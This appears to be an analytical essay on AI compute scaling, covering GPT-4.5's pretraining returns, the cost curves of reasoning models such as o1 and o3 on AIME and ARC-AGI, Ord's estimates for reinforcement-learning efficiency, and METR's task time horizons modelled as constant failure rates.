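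A shortage of new text could leave a model with a higher loss than the curve of loss against compute predicts, even if the 2022 formula still held. If OpenAI had made the model ten times larger but trained it on no more text than before, the formula would predict a 28% cut in the reducible loss instead of 34%, assuming GPT-4 had the best split between size and data. Making the model ten times larger again on the same text would cut the remaining reducible loss by only 18%.

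### What the public evidence supports

OpenAI tracks both the loss it predicts for a model and the loss the model reaches, but it never published either for GPT-4.5. In an April 2025 discussion of the training run, excerpted in Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, OpenAI staff described predictable test loss as a defining feature of the GPT models. They measured test loss partly on the company's internal code, which they knew the model had not seen in training. They also said they had become "much more data bound" for some kinds of data.

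Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen whether adding similar amounts of compute and data still brought the returns it used to. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen replied, and said that GPT-4.5 had landed where projections from earlier models put it. Chen had access to the loss curves, but OpenAI was also launching a product that day. He said OpenAI chose the name because the model's performance matched what a GPT-4.5 should achieve. Since OpenAI chose the name after seeing the results, that match is not independent evidence that scaling still works.

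OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4.5's gains on standard benchmarks were similar to those from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*. That contradicts Bloomberg's sources, unless the two sides used different baselines. Bloomberg's sources compared Orion with OpenAI's existing models, which by then included GPT-4o. Months of post-training may also have improved the model between the two assessments.

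*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post on the blog tmychow, tests GPT-4.5 against a scaling trend without needing the model's loss. It uses eight Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, that Meta released within eight months in 2024. Because the releases were so close together, the post assumes that Meta's methods barely changed and that compute explains most of the difference in scores. It fits a trend to benchmark scores against pretraining compute, extends it to ten times GPT-4's compute, and finds GPT-4.5 on or above it.

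This is weak evidence against a large shortfall. The tenfold figure is an interpretation of OpenAI's ambiguous wording. Post-training had also improved since the Llama models, and developers may have aimed it at the benchmarks, so it could hide weak pretraining. Lourie and colleagues also found that scores on many individual tasks do not follow a simple curve as loss falls.

Gwern had listed several things that could have gone wrong with the new models, and the release evidence bears on some of them. Test scores had not stagnated, since GPT-4.5 gained 18 points over GPT-4o on GPQA, a benchmark Gwern had named. Users were not indifferent either, though OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on only 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the type. The best explanation is that the increase in compute was too small. Gwern had said that subtle gains would be unsurprising if compute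 grew tenfold over GPT-4 instead of the usual hundredfold. The model may also have learned to predict text less well than it should have, but only its loss could settle that.

The public evidence supports the claim that returns diminished along the known scaling curve, and it shows that GPT-4.5 was poor value compared with reasoning models on many tasks. It cannot show that GPT-4.5 fell below the curve. The most direct claim in the November reports that a model did was about Claude 3.5 Opus, and it relied on one anonymous person's account of how well a model of that size should have performed.

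### Why GPT-5 used less training compute

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* reports that GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified. That was about twice GPT-4.5's score, yet GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that a hundredfold increase in compute from GPT-4 would have required on the order of 10^27 FLOP for pretraining alone.

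Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction partly to better returns on post-training compute. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found techniques that made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, while adding far less to the total. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques allowed a developer to cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one with $200 million of pretraining. The estimate rests on limited data and varies by benchmark.

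The other reason was time. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5 or a still larger model. But post-training a large model takes more experiments, computing power and specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

This account is an outsider's inference, but it explains why a company might stop scaling pretraining even if the scaling law still held. A pretraining run can improve a model as much as the law predicts and still be a worse investment than a cheaper way of improving the same product.

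This does not show that progress had become cheaper overall, because Epoch AI counts only the final training run. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of the company's 2024 compute went to experiments. A sceptic about self-improvement could point out that the better method came from a fast-growing research effort. If each new method takes more experiments to find than the last, returns are now diminishing in research rather than in training.

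### Pretraining scale after GPT-5

Epoch AI expected the retreat to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and tripling it would then cost about as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI concluded that this growth could not last much more than a year, and that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that shortages of good text or of tasks for reinforcement learning might prevent this.

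OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but has not published the model's training compute. No public estimate for the leading closed models of 2026 shows whether pretraining compute has resumed its earlier growth. The definition of training compute is also uncertain. Epoch AI notes that a developer can use a large model to generate training text for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one.

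Higher scores in 2026 cannot settle the dispute over GPT-4.5, because developers can raise scores by methods including more pretraining, more reinforcement learning, more computing power for each answer and better algorithms, and the published results do not separate their effects. A direct test would compare the loss of increasingly large models, including one at least as large as GPT-4.5, on the same unseen text before post-training. OpenAI could use its internal code as that text, but outsiders would still need the training compute figures to tell whether the largest model was on the scaling curve.

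## OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the cost of reasoning models

In September 2024, before it released GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that uses extra compute both in training and when answering questions. During training, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. When someone asks a question, the model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The compute used to run a finished model, including to write these chains of thought, is called inference compute. A developer pays for training once but for inference on every question.

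### The o1 chart

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, charts the model's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. One panel plots accuracy against training compute and the other against inference compute, and in both the points lie close to a straight line. Epoch AI thinks the training panel includes only compute used for reinforcement learning, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with unfinished pretraining.

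The accuracy axes are ordinary, but the compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them. A straight line on such a chart means

score = s + b·log₁₀(C)

where C is compute, s is the score at one unit of compute, and b is the number of points gained each time compute grows tenfold. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates that accuracy in the inference panel climbs from about 20% to 80% over a hundredfold range, which makes b about 30. If a score of 20% costs one unit, 50% costs ten and 80% costs a hundred. The first 30 points take nine extra units and the next 30 take ninety. Ord had already pointed out, in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, that charts of this kind look like healthy progress at first glance, although equal gains cost exponentially more.

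In the pretraining scaling laws, each multiplication of compute brings a fixed proportional gain. Here it adds a fixed number of percentage points of accuracy, which is the harsher version of the 2010 sceptic's rule about doublings. The difference arises partly because the accuracy scale stops at 100%. o1's odds of a correct answer rise from 1-to-4 to 4-to-1, a sixteenfold improvement for a hundred times the compute. That is a power law with an exponent of about 0.6, so returns still diminish when measured in odds, but much less steeply.

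OpenAI also gave o1 many attempts at each AIME problem and combined the results.

| Attempts per problem | How the final answer was chosen | Average solved, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The only attempt | 11.1 |
| 64 | The most common answer | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | The answer ranked highest by a learned scoring function | 13.9 |

On the AIME math exam, o1 solved an average of 1.4 more problems with 64 times the compute. Another sixteenfold increase added 1.4 more, though some of that gain came from a better method of choosing the final answer. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, 64 attempts raised o1's score from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting across attempts helps only if the right answer is already among the most common ones.

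Extra attempts help much more when something outside the model can check them. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allows 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points by choosing its submissions carefully, and would have averaged 156 by choosing at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 without any selection, above the gold-medal threshold. Some AI research problems also allow many checks, such as making code run faster, but ten thousand attempts are impractical when each check is a long training run.

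### o3 on ARC-AGI-1

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples, and the solver must find the rule behind them and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are easy for most people, but GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, had already reported that the reasoning model o1 took 70 hours on 400 public puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes.

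In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, o1's successor, on 100 unpublished puzzles. At OpenAI's request, it ran the model at two settings, one using 172 times as much compute as the other.

| | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
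| Cost per puzzle, at ARC Prize's current estimate | $26 | $4,560 |

Dividing tokens by attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt at both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts at each puzzle rather than longer ones. The model solved about 12 more puzzles, roughly halving its failures, at an extra cost of about $453,000, or about $38,000 per additional puzzle. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to do one.

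The dollar figures depend on a guess about price, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded an original cost of $6,677 for the lower setting on 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised its estimate for the lower setting from $20 to $200 a puzzle. Ord (2025) remarked that people had told him the price would soon fall, but it had risen tenfold. The figures in the table use the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, which ARC Prize adopted in December 2025.

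| Price used | Lower setting, per puzzle | Higher setting, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024, about $60 per million tokens | $20 | about $3,400 |
| March 2025, about $600 | $200 | about $34,000 |
| December 2025, $80 | $26 | $4,560 |

ARC Prize did not publish a cost for the higher setting in December 2024, so the first two figures in the last column come from applying the same token prices to 57 million tokens. The compute used at each setting is the same across all the estimates, so the 172-fold ratio between the settings is solid, but the cost in dollars is uncertain by a factor of ten.

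OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so the scores may partly reflect the training. ARC Prize still had little doubt that the jump from GPT-4o was real, and argued that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same result. Its report shows very poor returns from giving o3 more compute, but a large gain from the new method.

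The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, with less inference compute and no direct training on the puzzles. It scored 41% at the low setting and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). At the high setting it often failed to return an answer. On puzzles it solved at both medium and high, the high setting used more tokens to reach the same answers.

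### The same scores at lower prices

Later models reached o3's scores for far less money. The November 2025 figures in this table come from a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), which presumes the cost of Deep Think, Google's slower and more expensive reasoning mode. The figures for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro are ARC Prize's, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

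| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Early o3, lower setting | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | Early o3, higher setting | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 |
| 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

In eleven months, the cost of scoring about 75% fell by a factor of about 50, and the cost of scoring 87.5% fell by a factor of about 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro then outscored both settings of the early o3 at roughly one nine-thousandth of the higher setting's cost. The early o3 gained about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Extrapolating that trend in December 2024 would have put the cost of a 98% score at around $450,000 per puzzle.

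The whole curve moved, so a forecast based on the slope at one date would have been wrong by a factor of nearly a million. The slope did not obviously improve. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model from July 2026 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at both high and maximum reasoning effort. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind, the extra effort raised its score from 88.3% to 90.4%. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically level off as a model gets more time to think.

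Some of the improvement may be specific to these puzzles, which had been public for years, so developers could have trained on similar ones. By the end of 2024, a large combination of cheap programs from an ARC Prize competition already scored 81% on a private set. Prices also include profit margins and discounts, so a fall in price is not the same as a fall in compute. Still, scores also rose and prices fell on ARC-AGI-2. The released o3 scored 2.9% at $2.52 a puzzle in April 2025, and Gemini 3.1 Pro later scored 77% at $0.96.

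### Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning

Besides doing research to move a curve, developers could spend more compute on reinforcement learning. In his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated that it takes about a hundred times the reinforcement-learning compute to match the benefit of ten times the inference compute.

He derived this from the two panels of the o1 chart, which both seem to cover a hundredfold range of compute. Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so the same gain needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute would therefore take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement learning compute.

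Those readings are approximate. Taken literally, a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute means going from 20% to 80% takes about 4,300 times the compute. Ord rounds this up because the slope looks almost exactly half as steep. He checked his estimate against a chart from the launch of o3, in which accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement-learning compute grew 10,000-fold. That slope implies about 7,400 times the compute for the same 60-point gain.

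Ord also tested his rule by comparing models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. This fits his rule that a tenfold increase in training is equivalent to about a threefold increase in inference. On SWE-bench and GPQA, o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This is weaker support because OpenAI has not said how much reinforcement learning it used for GPT-5, and the result fits the rule only if Ord is right to assume another tenfold increase.

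Ord compared this with pretraining using estimates by Andy Jones and Epoch AI that 1,000 times the inference compute is worth about 100 times the training compute. By his rule, matching the usual hundredfold step between numbered GPT models would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, which he calls "breathtakingly inefficient scaling". One cause is that the model learns little from each attempt. In pretraining it gets a correction for every token, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and then get feedback only on whether the answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

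#### The low starting point

Reinforcement learning still gave good returns for its compute at first because developers had used so little on it, as in Epoch AI's account of GPT-5. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold at each step while pretraining stays the same, the first step adds compute equal to 9% of pretraining, and the second adds 90%.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute, relative to pretraining | Increase in total from the last step |
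|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each step raises scores on a test like AIME by about the same amount, roughly 16 points by Ord's readings. The first step increases a developer's training compute by 9%, while the last multiplies it by more than nine.

Published figures suggest that developers initially used little compute for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for training DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from a Chinese company, compared with the roughly 10^25 FLOP that Ord gives for pretraining today's models. That gap may have closed quickly. In July 2025, xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart suggesting that it had used as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining. Ord calculated that a further millionfold increase from there would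 require replacing each of the 200,000 chips in xAI's data centre with five data centres of the same size, and using five years' worth of the world's electricity.

In February 2026, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had about one more tenfold increase available before reinforcement learning matched pretraining. Developers could probably afford another after that, since GPT-4.5 had shown they could pay for ten times the usual training run. By his rule, those two increases together are worth about as much as ten times the inference compute.

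### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's reply that same month, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts that spending more on inference often beats spending more on reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already do with enough time. But it treats the 10,000-fold figure with caution, because Ord had to read slopes from a few points on a chart without numbers.

Better training methods may also change the slope. In a comparison that Epoch AI cites, one reinforcement-learning method, Scaled RL, improved more than twice as much with each multiplication of compute as GRPO, a common alternative. Those experiments used far less compute than o1 or o3, so they cannot directly correct Ord's estimate, but they do show how fragile it is. If OpenAI's training line became twice as steep, it would match the inference line, and a 100-fold increase in training compute would achieve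 what Ord thinks takes a 10,000-fold increase. Epoch AI suspects a similar improvement has happened since o3, because OpenAI had little reason to economise while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost.

Ord's exchange rate also cannot hold for every model. OpenAI's tests on AIME provide a rough check. GPT-4o scored 9.3% with one attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote of 64 attempts, while o1 scored 74.4% with one attempt. Voting is only one way to use inference compute, but no plausible amount of voting would have closed that gap. Epoch AI points out more generally that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference.

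Ord partly allows for this, because he thinks reinforcement learning mainly helps by teaching models to use long chains of thought productively. In his analysis of the first reasoning models, training noticeably improved results at a fixed answer length, but letting the model write about 30 times as much improved them much more. His exchange rate is best read as comparing two ways to improve a model that already reasons. On that reading, the initial reinforcement learning was worth far more than any added later. Ord also acknowledges that his straight lines have a limit, because he expects each to be the middle part of an S-shaped curve that will flatten.

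The dispute matters less if inference becomes cheap. Ord worried that companies would have to pay for 30 or 100 times as many tokens on every question, a cost that doesn't shrink when more people use the model. Epoch AI answers that the price of any fixed level of ability falls quickly.

### The price of a fixed ability

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In one of its examples, from April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch's own set of difficult mathematics problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

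These falls come partly from newer chips that cost less per FLOP and better software that gets more tokens from each chip. Developers also train models to reason more briefly, and train smaller models on the worked answers of larger ones (distillation). At Epoch AI's fastest rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first managed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

A steady fall in price offsets logarithmic returns, just as Lu's efficiency doublings do for pretraining. If the price falls tenfold a year, the score a fixed budget buys on the o1 line rises by the same number of points every year.

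Epoch AI has doubts about how long this will continue. Models below a certain size may be unable to do general work, however carefully developers train them. Distilled models tend to be more brittle, and they do unusually well on benchmarks, so the price of reaching a fixed test score may fall faster than the price of equally good work.

#### Rising prices at the frontier

The price of matching last year's models can fall while what people pay for the best model rises. Ord argues in *The Scaling Series* that cost may be growing exponentially for the most capable AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. Over seven years, the number of parameters in models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they produced per task about 100,000-fold. Efficiency gains offset some of the added cost. Ord has data for only part of the period, and he later described the evidence for a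 trend as weak and noisy.

A model can cost more to use even when its price per token stays the same. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, Google kept the token price of Gemini 3.8 Flash the same as its predecessor's in 2026, but the cost per task rose about 40%, to $0.58, because the model wrote 30% more tokens and took more turns on multi-step tasks. It also scored 3 points higher on the firm's index. Whether it is more expensive therefore depends on whether the buyer needed the 3 points, so price per token, price per task and price for a fixed level of ability can change in different directions.

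Developers can afford rising costs if better answers are worth enough. In a post that a commenter raised in the 2026 discussion thread, OpenAI showed charts of its compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year, and argued that the growth in compute drove the growth in revenue. Ord accepted the figures but doubted the explanation, because it would require revenue to rise almost exactly in proportion to compute even as the company moved from pretraining to reasoning models. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could buy.

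### Reasoning models in a self-improving loop

If AI researchers have a fixed stock of chips and each answer takes a hundred times as many tokens, they can produce only a hundredth as many answers. In Jones's model, that would cut the research workforce a hundredfold. Using the extra tokens is worthwhile only if one careful answer is more valuable than a hundred quick ones. That may be true for a proof that no quick attempt would find, but it was clearly false on ARC-AGI-1, where the higher setting solved only 12 more puzzles with 172 times the compute.

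Falling inference prices help such a loop because the same budget can run more AI researchers. But if the loop's stock of chips is fixed, price cuts due to newer chips or lower profit margins don't count, because they come from outside the loop.

Developers can also use inference to train better models. A developer gives a model a great deal of time to work out good answers, trains a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly, then gives the new model the extra time and repeats the process. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification, and lists a form of recursive self-improvement among its possible results. The cost per round can be modest, because the developer pays for the long reasoning only while preparing the training data. The method depends on how much of the gain each new model retains, which no developer has published for its leading models.

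Ord also points out that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the result. A program can check whether training code runs faster, but it mostly can't check whether a research question was the right one to pursue. Reinforcement learning could therefore leave an AI researcher very strong at some steps and much weaker at others, and the weaker steps would limit its overall work.

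All of these methods have diminishing returns. In both reinforcement learning and inference, each further gain of the same size requires a multiple of the compute used for the last one. Early gains took little compute because developers started from such a low level. Each new use of compute offers this benefit only once, so a developer can get it again only by finding another use that nobody has yet scaled very far.

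Ord grants that researchers might always find a new way to spend compute, so that a long upward trend consists of many separate curves, each flattening as the next takes over. He says this happened with Moore's Law. His own forecast is more cautious. He expects the contribution of compute scaling to AI progress to fall by about half, with noticeable slowing from 2027 onwards, so strong results in 2026 do not contradict his forecast. The forecast depends on how often researchers find new ways to spend compute and how much effort each one takes. Two such methods arrived together in 2024, which is too few to estimate either.

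## Time horizons and how the choice of measure changes the answer

METR measures AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, which, unlike a test score, has no ceiling at 100%. That length has grown exponentially since 2019, and on this scale the returns to compute can appear to increase.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It is the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and the model usually finishes much sooner. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone.

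METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR paid skilled contractors to do the task and averaged the successful times. For the rest, a researcher estimated the length. A model attempts each task several times, and METR fits the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1.

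| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first five figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty term that had made every curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the January figures for 2025 models may be somewhat high. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

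The Mythos Preview figure appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. METR added an early version of the model to its chart in May 2026 and warned that "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* showed no further additions as of mid-August.

### Horizon growth and compute growth

Suppose the horizon doubles every four months, which is eightfold growth a year, while training compute grows fivefold a year. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over time are related by a power law, and here the exponent is ln 8 / ln 5, or about 1.3. Ten times the compute would then go with a horizon about 20 times as long, which looks like increasing returns.

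Developers also improved their algorithms over the same period. If better algorithms triple effective compute each year, effective compute grows 15-fold and the exponent falls to ln 8 / ln 15, or about 0.8. Ten times the effective compute then goes with a horizon about six times as long, so returns diminish.

The answer also depends on which doubling time we use. METR's January estimates give three, depending on the starting year.

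| Doubling time | Period | Horizon growth per year | Exponent on training compute | Exponent on effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019–2025 | 3.6 times | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 6.9 times | 1.20 | 0.71 |
| 4 months | example above | 8 times | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 17 times | 1.77 | 1.05 |

Either exponent column can show diminishing or increasing returns, depending on the starting year. The choice of tasks also changes the exponents. In January, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. This shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises the exponent on training compute from 0.95 to 1.20.

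None of these exponents measures what compute does by itself. Any two exponential trends produce one, whether or not one causes the other.

### How much of the growth comes from compute

One way to isolate the effect of compute is to compare models of different sizes that a developer built with the same methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) did this with two open model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured only the Llama models on METR's tasks, and did so less carefully than METR usually does.

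The horizon rose in roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with an exponent of 0.45, so doubling it by adding compute alone would take about 4.6 times as much compute. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, partly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, but some flattening remained after the team corrected for that. The evidence covers only two model families, so the exponent for the leading closed models could be different.

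If compute accounts for only part of the growth, better algorithms must account for the rest. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that algorithms improved about 3.5 times a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37 times. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed this split as an input to a model of a software intelligence explosion. He combined the 3.5 times with growth in training compute of 4.5 times a year:

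software share = ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 4.5) ≈ 0.46

By this estimate, 46% of the growth in horizons came from better software and 54% from compute. Given the uncertainty about algorithms alone, the software share could be anywhere from 31% to 71%.

For recent years, the method implies implausibly fast algorithmic progress. If the exponent is still 0.45 and compute grows fivefold a year, a doubling time of 131 days requires algorithms to improve about 14-fold a year, and 89 days requires about 100-fold. The usual estimates are about threefold. More likely, developers found gains that barely show up in total training compute. They had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning, and they let models use far more inference compute on each task.

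That would make the recent pace partly temporary. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. Ord said in a discussion with Tremlett and readers that he would not be surprised if horizons kept rising partly because developers were spending more on inference. A benchmark that ignores cost would not show that spending.

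#### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues also built a forecast that assumes compute for experiments is the only input limiting algorithmic progress. Over time, algorithms and time horizons then both improve at rates proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast, horizons also grow half as fast.

They applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI model with a one-month horizon at 50% success would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The flattening in their data would lengthen the delays, so that a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. Including human researchers in their analysis changes little, because halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%.

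The forecast cannot be evidence against a software intelligence explosion, because its assumptions rule one out. It assumes that only compute limits algorithmic progress, so a million AI researchers would find better algorithms no faster than a hundred with the same compute. The paper describes this assumption as contestable.

### A constant chance of failure

A simple model can explain why horizons would follow a power law in compute. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of a task, counted in the time a person would take. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then

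P(success) = e^(−λt)

where λ is the failure rate per minute. This is the law of radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, ln 2 / λ. Halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, but only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. A long task resembles GPT-3's multi-digit sums, where one wrong digit spoils the answer.

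Suppose the failure rate falls as a power law in compute, λ = k·C^(−a). The horizon is then

h = (ln 2 / k)·C^a

If a developer multiplies compute by the same factor every year, the horizon also grows by a constant factor each year. Exponential growth in the horizon is therefore compatible with steeply diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.48, from the first row of the table above, halving the failure rate takes about 4.2 times as much effective compute, and each halving removes only half as many failures as the one before.

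Ord's model lets us convert METR's horizons into other units.

| Model | 50% horizon | Chance of getting through one minute | Failures per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 82.0% | 198 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 98.9% | 11.6 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 99.7% | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 99.9% | 1.0 |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6, the time horizon more than tripled, while the chance of getting through a minute rose by only about 0.2 percentage points. On a plot of the third column, progress would appear to have almost stopped.

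The failure rate fell much faster than loss did. By Epoch AI's constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute, while halving the failure rate takes 4.2 times. If both follow power laws, the failure rate is roughly proportional to the reducible loss raised to the power 2.7. Nobody has tested that relation directly.

#### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord drew his curves through METR's data for six agents and judged, without a formal comparison, that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. His model predicts an 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, and the measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a quarter. It does much worse on Opus 4.6, predicting an 80% horizon of nearly four hours where METR's fitted curve gives a little over one.

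In 2026 Ord changed his mind, after Fergus Hamilton fitted curves in which the failure rate can change during a task and found that it fell as the task went on. In these curves the expected number of failures grows with time t as t^κ, with κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. Halving the failure rate throughout a task then multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), or between 2.2 and 3.2. The horizon would still be a power law in compute, but with the larger exponent a/κ, so its growth would exaggerate how much more reliable the agent had become.

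Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a horizon curve cannot show what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent then completes 59% of one-hour tasks. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, the agent would complete 35% of two-hour tasks, but it completes 47% because it still succeeds on most of the easy ones. The failure rate seems to fall with task length even though it is constant within each task.

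The tasks in METR's data vary widely in difficulty. Among those that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao therefore compared repeated attempts at the same task, because how often they agree shows how much tasks differ. He found no model for which the data established a falling failure rate. For the five most capable models in METR's original data, the results suggested that the chance of failure rises more than proportionally with human time. In the newer data, the result depended on whether contractors had timed the tasks. The paper is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the mathematics, and its conclusions rely on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. If Zhao is right, halving the failure rate less than doubles the horizon.

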